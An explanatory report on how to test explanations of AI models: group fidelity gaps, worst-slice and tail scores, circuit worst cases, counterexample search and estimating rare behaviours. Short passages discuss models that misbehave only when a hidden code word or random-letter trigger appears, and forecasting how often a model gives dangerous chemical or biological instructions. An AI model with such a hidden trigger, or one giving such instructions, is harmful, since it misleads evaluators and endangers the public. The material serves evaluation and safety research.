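Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to close the gaps. They fitted LIME's linear function twice, giving extra weight the second time to the altered copies that the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. Training decision trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not help on most datasets.

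### When equal fidelity is not enough

Explanations can be equally faithful for every group and still be poor. A description that is right 60% of the time for each group, for example, has no gap between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure cannot distinguish explanations that reflect the real reasons for every group's decisions from ones that are generic for everyone. The lowest group score is therefore more informative than the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation with the highest worst-group fidelity than to aim for equal scores.

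Even high, equal scores can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A description correctly predicts 90 decisions in each group, but its ten errors for men are all approvals predicted as refusals, and its ten errors for women are all refusals predicted as approvals. The description therefore predicts 50 approvals in each group, and the model appears to treat men and women equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference in approval rates that an explanation shows is off by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions have opposite signs. A tester who wants to know whether a model is fair should therefore also record the direction of each error.

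### What causes the gaps?

To find out what causes fidelity gaps, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, created artificial data on two groups and changed one property at a time. They trained models on the data and explained them with LIME. The largest gaps they found between the groups, all for neural networks, were:

| Property changed | Largest gap (percentage points) |
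|---|---|
| The same feature predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| One group's training data lack part of its usual range | 4.5 |
| One group supplies little of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a relevant variable | 1.6 |

The biggest cause resembles an exception, because a rule holds for one group but not for the other. A neural network can learn both rules, but LIME has to approximate the network's behaviour with a linear function. Logistic regression is close to linear, and its gap stayed below 0.6 points even when the groups differed most.

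Collecting equal amounts of data from each group may therefore not make explanations equally faithful. When Mhasawade and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of men and women from the income dataset, the gap was still between 4.6 and 7.8 points. But the artificial data had only a few variables, so the ranking of causes may differ in other datasets.

Similar gaps occur with text. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 and four models based on BERT to test six methods that score how much each word contributed to a language model's output. Some of their data were sentence pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce significantly different results for male and female sentences, even when the researchers trained the models only on unbiased data. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing or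 masking words, so their scores are not directly comparable with the agreement rates above.

### Group scores for prose explanations

Most of this research concerns formulas, trees and word scores, but Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, scored explanations written in ordinary prose. They trained models to make predictions, such as whether an employee would leave, and used SHAP to find the three features that most influenced each prediction. Five language models then turned the SHAP results into short explanations for the people affected. The researchers checked whether each explanation correctly stated the features' values, order and direction of influence.

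On the employee data, GPT-4o mini's explanations gave the correct direction for the most important feature in 70% of cases for men but only 37% for women. The main cause was work experience. One to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. About 53% of the women and 26% of the men were in that range.

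The score for women was low mainly because many of them had one to five years of experience, a slice with a much lower score. In that slice, the explanations got the direction right in only 2 of 39 cases, or 5%. A tester who compared only men and women would have known that something was wrong, but not what to correct.

The language models also made mistakes when the facts did not seem to support a decision. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, the three most important features all pointed towards passing. Two Mistral models described some of these students' strengths as weaknesses, in one case telling students who had never failed a class about past "challenges". This happened more often to students in poor health, because their three main features more often all pointed towards passing.

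Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant gaps in faithfulness for the two most faithful language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, but found 19 among the other three. All of these scores measure faithfulness to the SHAP results, which are a summary of the model being explained. An explanation that repeats a SHAP result perfectly may still be a poor guide to what that model would do with another applicant.

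### Why the lowest of many scores can mislead

The lowest of many scores is partly a measure of bad luck. Suppose a description is right 95% of the time on every kind of input, and a tester divides 1,000 inputs into 50 slices of 20. A slice scores 80% or lower if the description is wrong on at least four of its 20 inputs, which has a probability of 1.6%. The chance that this happens to at least one slice is:

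1 − (1 − 0.0159)⁵⁰ = 0.55

The tester will probably find a slice that appears to score 80% or lower, even though the description has no weak spot. The chance of finding one that appears to score 85% or lower is 98%.

Larger slices mostly solve this problem. With 100 inputs in each slice, the chance that any of the 50 slices scores 80% or lower is less than one in 100,000. But dropping every slice that is too small would remove rare exceptions first, so it is better to collect or write more inputs for those slices. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose their 100 cases per dataset to represent small groups as fully as possible, but one comparison still had 98 foreign workers and only two other applicants.

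Confidence intervals also help, if they allow for the number of slices. The usual 95% interval for a score of 16 out of 20 runs from 56% to 94%, which excludes the true value of 95%, so the tester might conclude that the slice is unusual. But with 50 slices, a few results would probably look unusual by chance even if every description were equally good everywhere. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, the tester can divide 5% by 50 and calculate a 99.9% interval for each slice. For 16 out of 20, that interval runs from 41% to 98%, which includes 95%.

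Van den Bulck and colleagues used a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps they report. Balagopalan and colleagues averaged results over several training runs before picking the worst group, so that a bad result in one run would count for less.

The simplest check is to test the lowest-scoring slice again on new inputs. A slice with a true fidelity of 95% has only a 1.6% chance of scoring 80% or lower again, while one with a true fidelity of 70% has an 89% chance. The tester should report the new score, because choosing the slice for its low score biases the old one downwards.

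### Slices that nobody lists

No correction helps if the slice with the errors is missing from the list. Suppose there are equal numbers of older women, younger women, older men and younger men, and a description is wrong about 20% of the older women and 20% of the younger men but right about everyone else. It scores 90% for women, for men, for older people and for younger people. A tester who checks sex and age separately will not see that two of the four combined groups score only 80%.

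Making a slice for every combination of properties soon produces slices too small to score reliably. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so a test with 10,000 inputs would average fewer than ten per slice. Balagopalan and colleagues left out combined groups for this reason.

### Percentiles and tail means

A tail-weighted score doesn't need a list of slices because it ranks inputs by error size. One option is a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is a value that the errors on 95% of inputs do not exceed. Another is the tail mean, which is the average error over the worst fraction a of inputs. Financial analysts use the same calculation for large losses and call it conditional value at risk.

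Suppose two descriptions predict the bills produced by a pricing model. One is wrong by $1 on each of 1,000 bills. The other is wrong by $100 on ten bills and exact on the rest. Their scores are:

| Score | $1 error on every bill | $100 error on ten bills |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | $1 | $1 |
| 95th percentile | $1 | $0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | $1 | $20 |

The two descriptions have equal averages. The 95th percentile makes the second look perfect because it does not reflect the size of errors beyond that point, so only the tail mean reveals the large errors.

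But the tail mean has no such advantage when each prediction is either right or wrong. Let e be the share of wrong predictions, and count each one as an error of 1. If e is at least a, the worst fraction a consists entirely of wrong predictions, so its mean error is 1. If e is smaller, the worst fraction contains all the wrong predictions and some correct ones, so its mean error is e/a. In general:

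tail mean = min(1, e/a)

This is only the ordinary error rate, rescaled and capped at 1. The blanket and careful descriptions compared earlier have error rates of 2% and 2.45%, so their tail means for the worst 5% of inputs are 0.40 and 0.49. The blanket description still scores better, as it does on the average, even though it misses every exception.

A tail mean is therefore useful only if some errors count as larger than others, as they can when predictions are graded, for example. Errors in predicted neuron activations vary in size, so a tester could calculate a tail mean from the same results used for the correlation. For yes-or-no behaviour, the simulator could give probabilities. The tail mean is borrowed from finance, and its use for prose descriptions is still a proposal, although researchers have used high percentiles and maximum errors to evaluate circuits.

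### The worst cases of three circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. The first was the manual circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The second was for predicting argument names in Python documentation. The third was for sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year.

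They disabled the rest of the model by using its outputs from another input, and combined 1,000 test inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, for a million pairs per circuit. For each pair, they measured how much the circuit's probabilities for the next token differed from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. The divergence is zero if all the probabilities match. If the model gives a name a probability of almost 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is about 4.6.

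In the main test, any input could be paired with any replacement. In a milder test, the replacement had to resemble the input, for example by mentioning the same place and object. The results were:

| Circuit and test | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, any replacement | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Names, similar replacement | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python arguments, any replacement | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
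| Python arguments, similar replacement | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Years, any replacement | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Years, similar replacement | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When any replacement was allowed, the average for the names circuit was already poor. The milder test shows more clearly how an average can hide failures, because the mean was 0.59 but the maximum was 15 times as high. In one failure, the model correctly completed a sentence about Stephen and Jacob with "Stephen", while the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob".

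The names circuit did especially badly on sentences in which someone gave a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when a sentence mentions a romantic object. In the milder test, eight of the ten worst sentences they list mention a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Romance does not explain everything, though, because in the main test only six of the ten worst sentences mention a kiss or a necklace, and the other four mention a basketball. The test used only eight objects, so there may be others on which the circuit does worse.

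The years circuit was more robust. Its first choice matched the model's even in the ten worst cases of the main test. The worst inputs also have a simple explanation. When the starting year is 1694, only a few endings are possible, but replacing parts of the model with outputs from a sentence about 1601 makes almost any ending seem possible.

Some extreme results depend as much on the replacement as on the input. Seven of the ten worst cases for Python arguments used the same replacement function, which had an argument called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even when the function it was supposed to complete had no such argument.

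Other choices in how a circuit is run can have even larger effects. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing circuits that copy a token from earlier in a text. Keeping all outgoing connections from the selected components, instead of only those in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that circuits identified on common and rare tokens had different connections, but generally worked on the other group of tokens too. The difference in connections between these slices therefore did not reflect a difference in behaviour.

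### How many inputs does a percentile need?

A percentile measured on a sample may be too low, because the sample may contain too few of the worst inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many inputs a tester needs to avoid this. According to their table, a tester with 1,049 independent inputs can use the sixth-highest error as an upper limit on the 99th percentile, with 95% confidence.

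This works because ten or eleven of the 1,049 inputs should come from the worst 1% of the population, and there is a 95% chance that at least six do. If so, the sixth-highest error is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. The calculation does not depend on how the errors are distributed.

The number of inputs needed rises quickly for rarer failures. In the paper's table, an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a tighter margin takes 31,236 inputs. Neither limit bounds the size of errors beyond its percentile.

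Each sentence in the main test appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers therefore suggest treating them as only 1,000 samples, which they consider cautious. With 1,000 samples, the confidence for the 99th percentile is 93%.

### Why a single worst case may be noise

The maximum error depends on one input, so it is the least stable of these scores. That input may contain a typing error, the simulator may have misread the description, or the target may have given an unusual output by chance. Adding inputs can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so comparing a maximum from 1,000 inputs with one from a million is unfair. The mean of the worst 1% is steadier, and rerunning those inputs will show which errors persist.

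Untested inputs may produce larger errors than any found in a sample. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) set lower and upper limits on the largest error of sparse autoencoders and similar networks that stand in for parts of a language model. They found the lower limit by searching for bad inputs and the upper limit by mathematical proof. Training an autoencoder for GPT-2 with this proof in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90%.

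The guarantee covers only variations on given sentences, such as those made by replacing words with synonyms, and applies to one layer of the model at a time. It also concerns the autoencoder's numbers, not the words people use to label its features. A prose description has no equivalent proof unless someone first turns it into a program or formula.

### Weighting errors by harm

Testers can also weight each input by their estimate of how much harm an error on it would do. The harm-weighted score is the share of the total weight on which the description is right. In the earlier example of ChatGPT, a description that was wrong only for users who showed signs of suicidal intent scored 99.85%. It scores 86.9% if each of those users counts 100 times as much as anyone else, and 40% if each counts 1,000 times as much.

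A weighted score depends heavily on who chooses the weights. A company might base them on the cost of complaints, while a patient or loan applicant would care more about a wrong decision that is hard to appeal. People can also disagree about whether to minimize total harm or prevent the worst cases. Suppose an error on an exception is 1.1 times as harmful as one on an ordinary input. Per 1,000 inputs, the blanket description then does 22 units of harm and the careful one does 24.5. But the tail mean for the worst 1% is 1.1 for the blanket description and 1 for the careful one, so the careful description scores better on that measure despite doing more total harm.

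Estimates of harm can also rest on weak evidence. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who uses a model's predictions and explanations. They assumed that a poor explanation lowers the officer's chance of a correct decision from 92.8% to 90% when the model is right, but raises it from 65% to 68% when the model is wrong, because the officer is less likely to trust the mistake. If the model is right 90% of the time, a poor explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points on average. A 15-point fidelity gap would then affect about 200 of 60,000 applicants. But some of these probabilities come from a study of beer reviews and others are the researchers' assumptions, so the true effect could be quite different.

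Testers can avoid imposing their own weights by publishing the number of inputs, the number of errors and the size of the errors for each slice. A hospital and an insurer could then use different weights to calculate their own scores from the same test.

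## How can exceptions be found when random tests contain none?

Worst-slice and tail-weighted scores only count errors on inputs that the tester has tried. If a rare exception never appears in the tests, a description that omits it can still get a perfect score. Testers can run more random tests, oversample inputs they suspect, or search for inputs on which the description fails. In one experiment, a directed search took less than two seconds to find an error that 400 seconds of random sampling had missed. But every search covers some kinds of input better than others, so finding no errors means little without an account of how the tester searched.

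### How many random tests does it take?

If exceptions make up a share p of the inputs, the chance that n independent random tests include none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that a random test hits an exception, is 0.1%. The chance of missing every exception is then 90% with 100 tests, 37% with 1,000 and 5% with 3,000. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one exception.

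The same formula gives an upper limit on how common exceptions can be when n random tests find none. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If exceptions were more common than that, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. So after 1,000 tests without an exception, the tester can say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up at most 0.3% of inputs. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. Similar reasoning gives the sample sizes for percentiles of circuit error.

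If a model receives a million inputs a day, even a limit of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 exceptions a day. The limit also applies only to the population that the tester sampled.

One example of an exception may not be enough to describe it. A single odd output in 3,000 tests lowers the agreement rate by only 0.03 percentage points, and it could be noise or an isolated mistake. A tester needs about 9,150 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five cases of an exception that makes up 0.1% of inputs.

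### Testing suspected exceptions more often

A tester who suspects a particular exception can use stratified testing. This means dividing the inputs into groups called strata, testing each stratum separately, and then combining the scores according to how common each stratum is in use. If stratum i makes up a share wᵢ of the inputs and the description's agreement rate on it is Aᵢ, the overall agreement rate is:

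A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …

Suppose a tester suspects that a moderation model treats insults differently inside quotations. The model's logs show that 2% of messages contain a quotation. The tester draws 500 messages with quotations and 500 without, and gets these results:

| Stratum | Share in use | Tests | Correct predictions | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a quotation | 2% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
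| No quotation | 98% | 500 | 490 | 98% |

The description is right on 790 of the 1,000 test messages, but this 79% understates its agreement rate in use because the test contains 25 times the usual share of quotations. Weighting quotations and other messages by their usual shares gives 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 98%, or 97.2%.

An ordinary random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about 20 with quotations. The standard error of the agreement rate on those messages would be about 11 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in the stratified test. The stratified test estimates the overall rate slightly less precisely, with a standard error of 0.62 points instead of 0.52.

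Stratified testing also leaves fewer tests for exceptions that nobody suspects. Only 500 of the 1,000 tests cover messages without quotations. If they found no exceptions, the limit on the rate of any other exception among those messages would be 3/500, or 0.6%, about twice what 1,000 tests would give.

The result depends on accurate shares. If 4% of messages contain quotations, the overall rate is 96.5%. Counting quotations usually takes much less work than testing a description, so the tester can estimate the shares from a large sample of logs.

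### Searching for counterexamples to an explanation

Researchers can use a description to search for its exceptions by trying to refute its predictions. In OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, the researchers ran them through the model being explained, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that this raised scores but did not give the size of the increase in its summary.

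The size of the rise might not have shown how much the explanations improved. With top-and-random sampling, correcting "active on 'stop'" to "active on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" will usually leave the score unchanged, because the test seldom includes phrases such as "bus stop". A tester needs such phrases both to find the mistake and to measure the benefit of correcting it.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose as negative examples sentences that do not activate a feature but are similar to those that do. They also write each explanation as a set of components, which suits features that respond to several unrelated things. They then refine the explanation repeatedly with a tree-based method. They report that the component format and the refinement improved explanations, and that the similar negative examples revealed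 biases in existing methods.

The 20 random non-activating passages in a detection test usually include no phrase such as "bus stop". If the tester instead chooses 20 non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones, and half contain such a phrase, a judge using the explanation "active on 'stop'" will be wrong about those ten. The 50% error rate applies only to this set of passages. To estimate the error rate on ordinary text, the tester would have to reweight the results, as in stratified testing.

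Precision tests, which use new texts written to fit an explanation, can also provide counterexamples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases. Neuronpedia explained one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that explanation didn't activate it, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The other feature was said to respond to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

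Counterexamples can also test larger claims about what a feature represents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that seem to respond when a model reasons but might instead respond to words that often accompany reasoning. The researchers inserted suspect words into other texts to see whether the words alone would activate the feature. They also had a language model look for further counterexamples, which included altered versions of reasoning texts that no longer activated the feature. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that sparse autoencoders can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. An explanation such as "active during reasoning" would then wrongly include reasoning without the usual words and leave out other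 texts that contain them.

### Equivalence queries

Computer scientists have studied an ideal version of this search. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a rule for accepting or rejecting strings of symbols. It writes the rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. L* learns by putting two kinds of question to a teacher:

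- A membership query asks whether the rule accepts a particular string.
- An equivalence query presents a complete automaton and asks whether it matches the rule. If it doesn't, the teacher has to supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

L* revises its automaton after each counterexample and submits the new version to the teacher. A perfect teacher would reject any automaton that got an exception wrong, however rare the exception was.

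Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used trained recurrent neural networks as teachers in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its internal state, after each one. To answer a membership query, the researchers ran the network on the string. They had no practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly, so they approximated the answers.

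They first built a second, cruder automaton by grouping similar internal states of the network. They then looked for a string on which the two automata differed, and ran the network on it. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string served as a counterexample. If the cruder one was wrong, they split one of its groups and kept searching.

For comparison, they also answered equivalence queries by random sampling, with up to 1,000 strings of each length. They tested both methods on two networks that recognise balanced brackets, in strings made of 26 letters and the two bracket symbols. Each extraction had 400 seconds. The agreement rates below are for the networks' training strings, and the last column gives the deepest nesting of brackets that the extracted automaton handled correctly:

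| Network | Search method | Agreement rate | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Directed | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Directed | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random | 94.19% | 3 |

For the GRU, a common design for recurrent networks, directed search found ten counterexamples and random sampling found two. Deeply nested brackets are very rare in random strings. Of the 482 million possible strings of six symbols, only "((()))" is balanced and nested three deep. Longer strings offer more ways to reach that depth, but they are still unlikely to be balanced.

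The directed search also found mistakes by the networks. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The search took 1.6 seconds to find that this network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

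The 2,000 tests without an error had put the network's error rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. That limit may well have been correct for strings like those in the test set, about half of which were valid addresses. A string such as "25.net" may be extremely rare in that set, but it is an obvious test of whether the network checks for an @ sign.

Finding exceptions did not always lead to a good description. After 178 seconds on the email network, L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. They also note that their search can end with the two automata agreeing even though both differ from the network.

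The method is hard to apply to a large language model because it needs access to the network's internal states and L* requires answers without noise. Agents that can only run a function and read its output, like those in FIND, have to choose which inputs to test.

### Estimating behaviour that is too rare to sample

Sometimes a tester knows what kind of exception to look for but expects it to be extremely rare. For example, a description might state that a model never produces a certain word. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that n random samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than 1/n. The count will nearly always be zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

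One solution, importance sampling, extends the reweighting used in stratified testing to individual inputs. The tester draws inputs from a search distribution that makes the behaviour more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability u(x) in use and s(x) in the search, then:

probability in use = average over the search inputs of [u(x)/s(x) if the behaviour occurs, 0 if it doesn't]

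Suppose a model misbehaves only on messages that contain a code word, which appears in one message in a million. The tester puts the word into a tenth of the search messages and leaves them otherwise typical. Each message with the word has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. If the model misbehaves on 100 of 1,000 search messages, the estimated rate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, the correct value of one in a million.

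Wu and Hilton tested this on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would output a particular next token on random inputs of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

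Two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better one recorded these activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 recordings yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best results overall, followed by this recombination method. The simpler extrapolation method was hardly better than giving the same estimate for every token.

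Extrapolation has the advantage of not needing an example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. A tester couldn't find an input that produces a chosen code, but could still estimate how often that code occurs by treating the output as random.

In 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and kinds of input in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, because their loss function was undefined for estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu note that a tester would not know those probabilities in practice. They introduced a new estimation method and a loss function that accepts estimates of zero.

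The new method breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It first estimates how often the target token comes within some distance of being the model's top choice. Among those cases, it estimates how often the token comes closer, and it repeats this until the token is the top choice. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of the rare event. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion. The method works on the model's internal activations because activations, unlike text, can change gradually.

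Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, but every token in the test had a true probability above zero, so those zeros meant only that the search had failed. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were more often centred on the true values but more widely scattered. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted more heavily, the recombination method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

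All of these experiments involve single tokens and very small models. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make unsafe replies more common, then reweight the results.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to predict failures at larger scale. A language model can give different replies to the same query, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour in question. Suppose a model is described as refusing to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and it refuses all 900 test queries. The agreement rate is 100%, but the elicitation probabilities may show that some queries were more likely than others to get an explanation.

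The researchers extrapolate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law, so its magnitude shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should shrink by another quarter at each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000.

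Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

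The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the queries the model receives in deployment. That assumption fails if people change their requests after seeing how the model responds, or start using the model for something new. Also, the largest extrapolation in the experiments was about a thousandfold, far less than the step from a typical test to the billions of queries that popular models receive.

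### What a search can miss

A tester guided by a description tends to try inputs that the description brings to mind. Someone checking "returns the capital of any country" might try tiny countries, former countries and misspelt names. If the function also returns "Austin" for "Texas", none of those tests would reveal it. A random sample from a list of countries wouldn't reveal it either, however large, because the list doesn't include Texas.

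A model that writes test inputs has the same limitation. EleutherAI points out that, for the "stop" feature, such a model may write many sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". An unusual trigger is even harder to find. If the model being tested changes its behaviour only when its input contains one particular string of ten random letters, there are 141 trillion possible strings, and the description gives no clue to the right one.

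Jones and colleagues note that search methods that optimise their inputs may find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and may miss common ones by changing the wrong part of the input or stopping too early. A counterexample proves that the description is wrong somewhere, but the tester still needs to estimate how often such inputs occur.

When a search finds no exception, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a description omits an important exception. If the search would find it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.4%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 18.4%. For the email network, 400 seconds of random sampling had a low chance of finding an exception.

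Testers can estimate this detection rate by planting exceptions and counting how many the search finds, as Liu and Yang did with their altered clinical models. They should publish the rate with the number of inputs tried, where the inputs came from, what guided the search and how long it ran. The rate will be too high for exceptions unlike the planted ones, because people tend to plant exceptions they can imagine.
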